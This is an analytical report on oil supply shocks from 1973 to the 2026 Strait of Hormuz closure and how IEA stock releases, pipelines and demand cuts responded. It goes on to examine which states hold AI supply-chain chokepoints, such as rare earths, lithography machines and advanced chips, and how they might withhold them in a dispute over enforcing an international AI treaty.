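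OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day, or 25%, between August 1985 and the middle of 1986. The price fell from $32 a barrel to below $10 at its lowest, according to GlobalCapital. Adjusted for inflation, the price was close to its level just before the first shock in 1973.

Gately used a model of the oil market to explain why Saudi Arabia would choose this. He treated Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as one group, which was producing so far below capacity that it could raise output by a large percentage. If the group raised output to about 8 mb/d, the price would fall from $26 to $18, but the extra sales would make up for the lower price. At 11 mb/d, the price would fall to $10 and the group's revenue would fall by almost 20%. OPEC members with little spare capacity would lose revenue at any lower price.

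Low prices could also increase later demand for OPEC oil. In the same model, demand recovers to 25 mb/d in 1990 if the price drops to $10, but not until 1997 if it stays at $26. Gately presented these dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

By July the price was about $12, which he considered too low even for the Saudis. In August OPEC agreed to restrict output again, and in October King Fahd dismissed Yamani. Prices recovered somewhat but rose only gradually until 2000 (Fortune 2015).

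### Whether the oil weapon hurt its users

The Arab producers' revenue from 1974 to 1981 does not support some analysts' later claim that the oil weapon hurt them at least as much as their targets. The following estimate sets OPEC's pre-crisis price, output and annual revenue at 1 and adjusts for inflation.

| Period | Price | Output | Revenue per year | Revenue over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
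| 1974–78 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 1979 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1980–81 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

In eight years OPEC earned about as much as it would have in 27 years at the old price and output. Selling twice as much oil at the old price over those eight years would have earned it only 16 years' worth. The figures are rough and measure sales before costs, but no plausible correction would turn the gain into a loss.

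Much of that money came from importers, who also suffered a recession. Gately shows that OPEC's real revenue later shrank. In 1983–85 it was less than half its 1980–81 level, and in 1986 it was only slightly above its level before 1973. Even then, the producers were hardly worse off than if they had never raised the price.

The production cuts of 1973 caused only part of the gain, since the tight market would probably have raised oil prices anyway and the 1979 increase had another cause. The cuts also caused only part of the losses, because the second shock was behind much of the fall in demand. From 1974 to 1978, before that shock, OPEC still earned three times its previous income. Iran and Venezuela shared in this increase without cutting their output.

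The claim is more convincing about the producers' market. Demand for OPEC oil took about two decades to return to its 1973 level, and Saudi Arabia bore the largest cuts during that time. It could still sell the oil later, but income decades away was worth little at the time of the cuts. Gately calculated that a barrel sold for $60 after 2000 was worth $4.35 in 1986, at a discount rate of 10% a year. Adelman thought a rate of 20% or more was realistic for governments that needed money soon and could not be sure of staying in power, which would make the unsold oil worth even less.

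## How the importers' defences worked in later crises, 1979 to 2026

The importing governments first had a chance to use their new defences in 1979, but they largely failed to. They later released stocks together five times before Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. That closure cut off a larger share of the world's oil supply than the Arab producers had in 1973.

### The panic of 1979

Strikes and then a revolution cut Iran's oil output by nearly 5 mb/d between October 1978 and January 1979. Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced much of it, so importers lost about 2 mb/d, or roughly 4% of what they used. That was well below the 7% loss at which the IEA's sharing rules apply. Yet the official price of Saudi light crude rose from less than $13 a barrel at the end of 1978 to $26 in January 1980.

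Buyers caused much of this. The oil historian Daniel Yergin estimates that companies and their customers were adding about 3 mb/d to their stocks, which more than doubled the shortage. Japanese refiners were especially anxious. The large Western companies had lost control of much of their oil and stopped selling to outsiders, so the refiners had to bid for single cargoes, which eventually cost about $40 a barrel.

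In March 1979 the IEA's members promised to cut demand by 2 mb/d, enough to cover the loss. But each government chose its own measures, and governments faced no penalty for missing the target. In May the United States began subsidising imports of heating oil and diesel by $5 a barrel, and European governments complained that it was bidding oil away from them. Sweden, whose price ceilings encouraged companies to sell elsewhere, asked for help under the rule for a single member in difficulty. The agency handled the request informally and never ordered anyone to share oil.

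Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980 took more oil off the market than the revolution had, at least at first, but the price rose much less. Companies held the large stocks they had bought during the panic, and consumption was falling. The IEA urged its members to use those stocks and to keep their companies from bidding for single cargoes. This may have helped, but the request was much easier to follow than in 1979, when companies feared running out of oil.

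### Stock releases from 1991 to 2022

IEA members used the 1984 procedure for joint stock releases five times in the next four decades.

| Year | Cause | Amount made available | Crude price around the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | War over Kuwait | 2.5 mb/d, including cuts in demand | Fell by about a third in one day |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels | Back to its pre-storm level in about two weeks |
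| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels | Fell 6% on the day, recovered in about two weeks |
| 2022 (twice) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 183 million barrels | Rose 7% on the day of the first announcement |

The total for 2022 comes from Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). Prices on the day of a release mostly reflect other news, such as the allies' early success against Iraq in 1991. In March 2022 traders' worries about Russian exports outweighed the release of 60 million barrels. The US Treasury later estimated that the 2022 releases had reduced American petrol prices by up to about 40 cents a gallon, though the Treasury was part of the government that had ordered the largest release.

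The releases also came at different speeds. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the price of oil had roughly doubled by October, but the IEA waited until January 1991 to release any oil. After Katrina it released oil within days.

### Europe's loss of Russian gas in 2022

Russia supplied about 40% of the European Union's natural gas in 2021. In April 2022 its state gas company, Gazprom, began to embargo particular customers. It cut off Poland and Bulgaria for refusing to pay in roubles, and soon did the same to Finland and to Dutch and Danish buyers. In June Gazprom also began reducing deliveries to Germany, and by September it had stopped them. Russian pipeline deliveries to the European Union fell to about a fifth of their former level.

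Gas was harder to replace than oil, because most of it had come through fixed pipelines. Europe imported about 60% more liquefied natural gas (LNG) than the year before, mostly from the United States, and Germany rented floating terminals to receive it. EU governments agreed to use 15% less gas over the winter and cut slightly more. They also required storage sites to be 80% full by November, and companies filled them to about 95%. But European wholesale gas prices passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August, more than ten times their usual level before 2021, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros shielding households and firms.

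Luck also helped. The winter was mild, and China bought about a fifth less LNG because of high prices and its pandemic lockdowns. Europe also got some of its new supply at the expense of poorer importers. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not match European bids, and some of Pakistan's suppliers failed to deliver cargoes they had promised. Both countries had long power cuts that summer.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

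The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between the Persian Gulf and the open sea. Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day passed through it, a fifth of the world's oil. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), the flow averaged only 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May.

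Exporters sent some of the blocked oil by other routes, so the world lost less than the strait normally carries. Brookings' *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026) put the shock at about 20% of global supply, which is closer to the strait's normal traffic than to the net loss. Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026) gives the IEA's figures for April, the worst month the agency had recorded. Output in the affected Gulf countries was 14.4 mb/d below its pre-war level. World supply was 95.1 mb/d, which was 12.8 mb/d (12%) less than in February, compared with a loss of about 7% in the worst month of the 1973 crisis.

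Oil began to flow again after President Trump called off strikes on Iran on 11 June and the two countries reached an interim agreement. Baird Maritime's *Global oil supply to drop four per cent this year, IEA says* reports that Middle East loadings recovered to 20 mb/d at the start of July, then fell to 12 mb/d when the fighting resumed. They recovered again in September and October.

| 2026 | Oil leaving the Gulf | Crude price per barrel |
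|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 20 mb/d through the strait | About $70 |
| March to May | 2.7 mb/d through the strait | Peak of $144 for prompt cargoes |
| Early July | Middle East loadings briefly at 20 mb/d | About $70 |
| August to September | 7.6 mb/d through the strait in August | Above $105 in September |
| October | Crude exports by all routes at 82% of the pre-war level | Above $111 |
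| November to early December | Exports still above 80% | About $95 |

All recent flow figures are uncertain because many tankers now switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack. Scripps News' *Oil parked above $110 a barrel* (2026) reports that on 20 October the tracking firm Kpler counted slightly more oil leaving the wider region than before the war. The IEA estimated that total Gulf exports that month, including refined products, were 26% below normal.

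### The 400-million-barrel release

On 11 March the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the 2022 total. They had taken less than two weeks to decide. Oil prices still rose nearly 5% that day. Pakistan Today's *32 nations agree to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026) noted that the release would cover only about 20 days of the supply lost at the strait.

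That comparison assumes members could release 20 mb/d, far more than their pumps and pipelines could deliver. In May, the release was delivering 2.5 mb/d, about a fifth of April's net loss. At that rate the oil would last more than five months.

The IEA (2026) published each country's share the following week. The pledges came to 426 million barrels, including 28 million that Canada and Mexico would supply by pumping more. The United States promised 172 million barrels and Japan 80 million. Asian and Pacific members began supplying oil at once, and American and European oil was due from the end of March (IEA, 2026).

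Releases slowed after 21 July. That day the agency's director, Fatih Birol, reported in *IEA Executive Director statement on oil markets* that members had released about 290 million barrels, an average of 2.2 mb/d since the decision. By 7 October the total was only about 325 million, according to The National's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026). Members had released less than 0.5 mb/d over those 11 weeks, even though renewed attacks on shipping had pushed crude back above $100.

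One reason is that the agreement let each government release its oil over a period that suited its circumstances. Spain had delivered 3.7 million of its promised 11.5 million barrels by mid-October, according to The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026). Germany was still approving releases under the March plan. A cautious government could also argue that it was saving oil in case the war got worse. But because of the slowdown, oil companies had to use up more of their own stocks in August and September.

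The release of oil reserves sped up only after President Trump, facing midterm elections and record diesel prices, warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other countries put more fuel on the market. On 2 October the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, promised 100 million barrels. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) quotes analysts at the bank JPMorgan, who thought this was mostly oil that members had already pledged in March. The IEA's board agreed on 15 October to deliver the rest as soon as possible. The National's *IEA oil supply pledge to exceed target* (2026) reports that some members were releasing more than they had promised.

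A month later the agency said the remaining 71 million barrels would reach the market by the end of February 2027, according to Business Standard's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). The release, which members agreed to in the second week of the war, will therefore take about a year to complete.

The members still had plenty of oil. In October, Birol said that they held about 1.6 billion barrels, which he was keeping for "rainy days". By early December, however, the American reserve was at its lowest level since 1982.

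### Pipelines around the strait and oil from elsewhere

Only two Gulf producers could send much crude around the strait. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has one to Fujairah, just outside the strait. These pipelines had 3.5 to 5.5 mb/d of spare capacity before the war, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain had no comparable route.

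Exports from the two ports rose from 4.1 mb/d in February to 7.8 mb/d in June. Then the Houthis, an Iranian-backed force in Yemen, attacked shipping in the Red Sea, and by August exports had fallen to 5.5 mb/d. The pipelines had moved the oil from one dangerous sea route to another, but Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026) reports that by August the pipelines had saved more than 500 million barrels, an average of about 2.8 mb/d.

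Producers elsewhere added less. The IEA expected the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana to pump 1.6 mb/d more in 2026 than in 2025. American exports of crude and petroleum products reached a record 13.1 mb/d in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier, but some of that oil came from government and company stocks, so adding the exports to the stock release would count those barrels twice.

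China helped most on the buying side. It had spent months storing cheap oil before the war, and between February and May it cut its crude imports by 4.6 mb/d, or 40%. In May this cut freed almost twice as much oil for other buyers as the IEA's release was supplying. China is not an IEA member and had no duty to help. CFR's *Crude Calculations* (2026) credits its centralised energy planning and its long-standing fear of losing imported oil. China's refiners also resold some cargoes to other Asian buyers, presumably at a profit. In a crisis that threatened China more directly, the government could keep its stocks and buy more.

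### What filled the gap

From March to September, world supply was on average 8 mb/d lower than a year earlier, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). The IEA's figures suggest that the drop would have been roughly 12.4 mb/d without the pipelines and the extra output in the Americas.

| What covered the loss | mb/d | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower consumption | 4.4 | 35% |
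| Pipelines around the strait | 2.8 | 23% |
| Stocks | 2.4 | 19% |
| Higher output in the Americas | 1.6 | 13% |
| Surplus that had been going into storage | 1.2 | 10% |

The consumption figure is the average fall in the second and third quarters, from WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). Libnanews' *Oil* (2026) reports that world stocks had fallen by a total of 462 million barrels by the end of October, after rising by 52 million that month, so they had fallen by 514 million in the first seven months. The last row is the remainder, and it is consistent with the Hindustan Times report that the market had a surplus of more than 1 mb/d when the war began.

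The periods do not match exactly, and some of the new American output would have come without a war, but the order of the largest items is fairly clear. The IEA's emergency release supplied at most 1.5 mb/d of the oil from stocks, or about an eighth of the total gap. It may have supplied less, because companies could have stored some of the released oil themselves.

Lower consumption was the largest item, and for many users it was involuntary. Petrochemical plants cut production because they could not get the Gulf naphtha and petroleum gas they used as raw materials. In May the IEA forecast that consumption would fall by 2.45 mb/d in the second quarter, but it fell by about 5 mb/d.

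By October supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and the IEA expected a larger surplus in 2027. But in early December an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, quoted in The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026), estimated that the market was still missing about 5 mb/d, including 2 mb/d of Iranian exports that an American naval blockade had stopped. World stocks rose in October only because more oil was at sea. According to The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026), stocks on land kept falling, to their lowest since at least 2016.

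### Why crude stayed below $200

During the US-Iran war, Brent crude, the main international benchmark, peaked at about $126 a barrel on the futures market and averaged $101 up to 11 June, according to The Citizen's *Why oil prices haven't gone crazy despite 5 months of US-Iran war*. Some analysts had expected $150 or even $200 when the war began. Cargoes for prompt delivery cost more than futures, but their price only doubled, although the loss of oil was much larger than in 1973.

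Robin Brooks, an economist at Brookings, concluded in May that the shock "really wasn't all that traumatic". He pointed to South Korea, which replaced some of its Saudi oil with cargoes from Canada, Malaysia and elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). He thought prices had stayed moderate because demand did not have to fall much. But according to later figures, world consumption that quarter was nearly 5% lower than a year before, which counts against his explanation. South Korea's imports also fell, and it paid heavily for the replacement cargoes.

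The 1973 price rise implies an elasticity of about 0.05, which serves as a rough benchmark. At that elasticity, the price would have risen more than tenfold if consumption had fallen by the full 12% lost in April. Pipelines and new output had already reduced that loss, and stocks and the earlier surplus covered part of the rest, so consumption fell by only about 5%. At the same elasticity, that fall would still have multiplied the price by about two and a half, to roughly $175. The actual average price of $101 implies an elasticity of about 0.14.

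Government rationing and other restrictions explain some of the difference, because they reduce consumption without a price rise. Jet fuel and diesel prices also rose more steeply than crude prices in April, so consumers were responding to a larger increase than the crude price shows.

In 1973 and 1979 buyers rushed to fill their tanks. In the spring of 2026, by contrast, the large importing regions bought 11 mb/d less than a year earlier, while most estimates of lost demand were below 5 mb/d, according to Human Progress' *How the World Has Avoided an Oil Catastrophe So Far*. Many importers were using up stocks and putting off purchases, hoping the strait would soon reopen. They could wait because the world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage and the IEA had been forecasting a surplus of 3.7 mb/d for 2026 before the war, whereas the 1973 market had almost no spare supply.

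This calm depended on stocks that were running down. In July Birol spoke of "several cushioning factors" in the crude market. Gulf News' *Mid-East crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever* reported that by November the agency was warning that consumers were bearing more of the burden as the other buffers ran out.

### The shortage of diesel

Birol called it "myopic" to judge the crisis by the price of crude, since people use products made from it. The price of crude for prompt delivery fell by about a third between early October and mid-November. European diesel fell by only 11%, to close to $180 a barrel, which was still 77% above its pre-war price. American drivers were paying more than $6 a gallon for diesel in early October, compared with $3.60 a year earlier.

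The world was short of working refineries as well as crude. Attacks and a lack of export routes had shut nearly 3 mb/d of refining capacity in the Gulf, and Ukrainian attacks had damaged refineries in Russia. Even in October, Gulf exports of refined products were about half their pre-war level.

The stock release was badly suited to a diesel shortage. About 70% of it was crude oil, and the American share was entirely crude, which adds little to the diesel supply if refineries are already running at full capacity. IEA members held more than 200 million barrels of diesel in October, but the faster release included only a little over 20 million.

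The shortage also made the United States less willing to enforce other sanctions. In October the Trump administration lifted sanctions on Russia so that Russian diesel could reach the market. It gave up that pressure on Russia to cope with a shortage that another adversary had partly caused.

### The least protected importers

About 80% of the oil that passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025 went to Asia. Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that more than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30% of their oil through the strait.

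Some countries that relied heavily on the strait were better protected than others. Japan, Vietnam and the Philippines all got more than 75% of their crude imports through it, according to ABN AMRO's *Oil Market Monitor*. As an IEA member, Japan had to keep emergency stocks, and it could release 80 million barrels. Vietnam and the Philippines were not members and had no such obligation. The IEA's release helped them by lowering the world price, but it did not entitle them to any of the oil.

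Poor importers also had less money to bid for replacements. According to a World Bank report cited by CFR, the war had worsened Bangladesh's external balance and widened its budget deficit. In Nigeria fuel prices reportedly rose by nearly 50%, although the country exports crude oil. Many households in Asia and Africa cook with petroleum gas, and Gulf exports of it were still about half their normal level in October. More than 30% of the world's trade in urea, a common fertiliser, passed through the strait, so the closure threatened food production too.

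Natural gas had no route around the strait. Almost a fifth of the world's LNG trade went through it, most of it from Qatar to Asia, and an attack on 2 March shut Qatar's main plant. By July, other exporters had made up about 70% of the loss, mostly with gas from North America. But there was no international stock of LNG to release, and buyers without long-term contracts had to compete with Japan, South Korea and Europe for cargoes. As in 2022, much of the rationing happened through high prices.

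### Hormuz and the embargo of 1973

In both crises a state or group of states closed a chokepoint in retaliation. The Arab producers withheld their own oil and tried to choose which customers would suffer. Iran blocked a passage that its neighbours needed, including those that wanted to keep selling.

| | 1973–74 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was withheld | The Arab producers' own oil | Passage for most Gulf producers |
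| Largest net loss of world supply | About 7% | About 12% |
| Highest crude price compared with before | Almost four times (posted price) | About twice |
| Effect on those who imposed the cutoff | Higher revenue | Loss of most Iranian exports to a blockade |
| Spare supply outside their control | Very little | Large stocks, pipelines and a surplus |

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had strong reasons to help the importers in 2026, because every barrel they got around the Strait of Hormuz earned them money. Their pipelines to Yanbu and Fujairah kept more oil on the market than the IEA's emergency release added. In 1973, by contrast, Saudi Arabia held most of the world's spare capacity and was among those withholding oil. This change in the producers' position probably mattered as much as anything the importers had built since.

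Closing a route was also a less precise way to hurt an opponent than embargoing chosen customers. Iran's main opponent, the United States, is a net exporter of petroleum, and most of the physical shortage fell on Asian countries that had not attacked Iran. Americans did pay more for fuel, and the price became an election issue. The closure also gave Iran something to bargain with, since the interim agreement of June was meant to reopen the strait, but the fighting had resumed by July.

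The strait was still dangerous in December. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that several tankers had hit mines and warned ships against using routes Tehran had not authorised, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). But crude had fallen by about 20% in November, and International Business Times' *Oil Prices Jump Over $1 as Tanker Attacks and Mine Claims* quoted one analyst who doubted that the price could stay above $100 while so much oil was leaving the Gulf.

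If the strait remains risky for years, the IEA expects importers and producers to reduce their dependence on it, much as the importers turned away from OPEC after 1973. In its scenario, new pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand cut the oil that has to pass through the strait from 20 mb/d before the war to 8.5 mb/d in 2030 and less than 2 mb/d by 2035. Even then, the Middle East would export more oil than any other region.

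## What a chokepoint holder could withhold in an AI enforcement dispute

In an AI enforcement dispute, a state would cut off supplies in response to sanctions, rather than to a military attack as Iran did when it closed the Strait of Hormuz. Suppose an international agreement bans very large AI training runs, and inspectors find that one member has secretly carried one out. The other members freeze its assets and restrict trade with it. It then stops exporting something their AI industries need until they lift the sanctions. Only a chokepoint holder could do this, meaning a state that controls a stage of the supply chain that buyers cannot soon replace.

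A sanctioned state that withheld supplies to get the sanctions lifted would be demanding something easier to grant than the Arab producers did. In 1973 most importers could not have made Israel withdraw even if they had wanted to. Governments that had imposed sanctions could lift them at any time, and would save money by doing so. So the pressure might work better than it did in 1973, especially on governments that had joined the sanctions reluctantly.

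### No binding agreement yet

By late November 2026, no treaty in force limited how far states could develop advanced AI. Britain, the United States and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI in September 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that the convention exempts national security, does not explicitly cover private companies and, according to critics, has no means of enforcement.

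The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the US treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

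A UN conference in Geneva made little more progress. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human control, but on 21 November the conference agreed only to keep discussing a possible accord for two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### What draft agreements provide on sanctions

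Researchers have written draft treaties that go much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many. The agreement would also require states to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) under international monitoring.

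An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

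The council could only call for sanctions, so each government would decide for itself whether to impose them. A chokepoint holder could therefore threaten governments one at a time, much as the Arab producers sorted importers into friendly, neutral and hostile countries. The draft forbids members to retaliate against Protective Actions but not against the milder sanctions that should come first, so a state could respond to those sanctions by withholding supplies without breaking the clause.

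A member could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers may fail, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then endured sanctions. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently shut down each other's chips, or hardware locks that keep a chip running only while several governments renew its licence. These devices would create new chokepoints. A government with a shutdown switch could use it against a state that had left the agreement, but also in a dispute over sanctions.

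MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. Withholding these works against a country that depends on the coalition for them. If the violator controls one of them, the coalition loses part of its power to enforce the agreement and may need the violator's products.

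Harsher enforcement can also bring retaliation. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. When the two countries attacked Iran again eight months later, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist.

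### The main chokepoints and who holds them

China's strength is in refined minerals. It mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and has an even larger share of the later stages, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Business Standard (2025) puts China's share of refining capacity above 75% for several other minerals. Most of the remaining chokepoints are in the United States, its allies and friendly countries. The figures below for chips, software and cloud computing are rough industry estimates for 2025.

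| What a holder could withhold | Where control lies | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China | Over 90% |
| Rare-earth permanent magnets | China | Almost 95% |
| Refined gallium and germanium | China | Over 75% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | About 90% |
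| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 80% |
| Chip design software | United States (Synopsys, Cadence) | About 60% |
| Cloud computing of all kinds | United States (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | About 60% |

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light can print the finest patterns economically. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. Engineers need design software to lay out the billions of components on a chip and check that they will work.

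AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so a shortage of rare earths would first affect the equipment around them. Rare-earth magnets go into disk drives, cooling fans and the motors of factory machines. Gallium goes into power and radio chips, and germanium into optical fibre.

Chinese control of minerals is loosening only slightly. In its 2026 critical minerals outlook, the IEA found that new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia had modestly reduced the concentration of rare-earth refining. For other minerals, the leading country's average share of refining rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The Bank of Finland's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) describes rare-earth capacity outside China as relatively small.

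More than one government can control the same product. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but American export rules can also block machines that contain American technology. Washington can use similar rules to block chip shipments from Taiwan to China. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

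A developer can easily withhold an AI model that customers reach over the internet, because it can close their accounts within minutes. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model, although later versions may not be available.

The danger depends on which member breaks the agreement. If China did, the others would mainly risk losing minerals. If the United States did, they could lose design software, cloud computing, AI models and most advanced chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan also hold very strong positions, but they would find it harder to use them alone because ASML needs mirrors from Germany and light sources from the United States, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. Any of these suppliers could cut them off in return.

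### China's rare-earth controls of October 2025

In a dispute over trade and technology, China has already shown how a threatened cutoff of minerals might work. In April 2025 it imposed export controls on seven heavy rare earths, and the IEA reports that some carmakers had to slow or temporarily stop production. In October it announced much wider controls. These would also have covered goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths or technology, so a magnet maker in Europe could have needed Beijing's permission to supply a customer in another country. Chinese officials said they would decide case by case whether to allow exports used to make the most advanced chips.

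Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November 2025 China suspended the October controls for a year. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while the two countries negotiated over trade, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and extended that suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). With such short extensions, China can keep the threat available without carrying it out.

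The IEA estimates that full use of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is the value of the cars, electronics, weapons and energy equipment that depend on the minerals. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because some factories could use stocks or find other suppliers.

According to the IEA, tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the price of a car. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase would add less than half of one per cent. A carmaker would readily pay that to keep its factory running, so even a very high price would hardly reduce demand. The market is also so small that China would lose relatively little revenue by withholding rare earths. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, could afford to cut its oil exports in 1973 because it earned more than it could spend.

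Price differences also show how far export controls can divide a market. In spring 2026, gallium and two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium cost almost three times as much. Traders would normally close such a gap by buying in China and selling in Europe. The controls prevented this, even though one supplier's pure gallium is as good as another's. In 1973, by contrast, every oil importer faced the higher price, whether the Arab exporters considered it friendly or hostile.

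### How AI supplies differ from oil

The chokepoints differ from one another as much as they differ from oil.

| | Oil | Refined minerals | AI chips | Chipmaking machines | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers use another supplier's version? | Usually | Usually, if pure enough | With new software and testing | Rarely | With some work |
| What happens to supplies they already have? | They burn them | They use them up | The chips work for years | The machines work if serviced | They lose access at once |
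| Does a stock keep its value? | Yes | Mostly | No, newer chips overtake it | Spare parts do | There is nothing to store |
| How many other suppliers are there? | Many | A few small ones | Few | None for the most advanced type | Several |
| How long does a substitute take? | Often a decade | Several years or more | A decade or more from nothing | A decade or more | As long as getting chips |
| Do they need servicing and updates? | No | No | Some | Constantly | The provider does it all |

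A refinery built for one grade of oil can often process another after some adjustment. An AI developer that loses access to Nvidia's chips may have to rewrite programs that its engineers have refined for years. A rival's chips may also come from the same factories in Taiwan. A chip factory is even less flexible, because engineers adjust each step of production to particular machines.

New sources of supply take years to develop in both industries. The North Sea, Alaska and Mexico took more than a decade to add 7 million barrels of oil a day. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024, although it already knew the process and could buy every machine it needed. Scher and colleagues think that a country without existing chips or their supply chain might need a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure. ASML spent about two decades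 developing extreme ultraviolet lithography.

Minerals should be easier to replace, since the chemistry is well known, but processing them also requires specialised equipment and experienced staff. For one important step in making the best magnets, the IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China, whose machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Refineries outside the leading country cost about 50% more to run on average. Existing and planned refineries in other regions could process about two-thirds of the rare earths those regions expect to mine in 2035, and planned magnet factories could process only a third.

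A chokepoint holder could also withhold maintenance. ASML's engineers maintain its most advanced machines at the customer's factory and replace worn parts. If they left, the factory could run for a time on spare parts, but its output would fall as machines broke down. ASML can reportedly also disable the machines remotely, while an oil exporter has no such power over oil it has already delivered.

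### Falling behind instead of running out

A country that loses its oil imports must use less oil once its stocks are gone, while a country that loses its supply of AI chips can keep using the ones it has but falls behind countries that are still buying.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, and it came equally from two sources. The number of chips grew 1.6 times a year, and so did the performance of each chip. Suppose an importer had been growing at the same pace and then received no more chips. After *t* years, its performance as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been is:

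relative performance = 2.5^(−*t*)

After six months this is 2.5^(−0.5) = 0.63, so the importer has 63% of the computing power it would have had. Some chips will also fail and not be replaced, so the last column below assumes that a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year.

| Length of cutoff | Relative performance if no chips fail | If 10% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 77% |
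| 6 months | 63% | 60% |
| 1 year | 40% | 36% |
| 2 years | 16% | 13% |

The first months of a chip cutoff are much less dangerous than a complete loss of oil, because existing AI services keep running and the importer has time to negotiate or look for other suppliers. But a long cutoff does lasting damage. Refineries could soon run as before when oil started flowing again in 1974, whereas an importer that resumed buying chips after two years would need more than six times its existing computing power to catch up.

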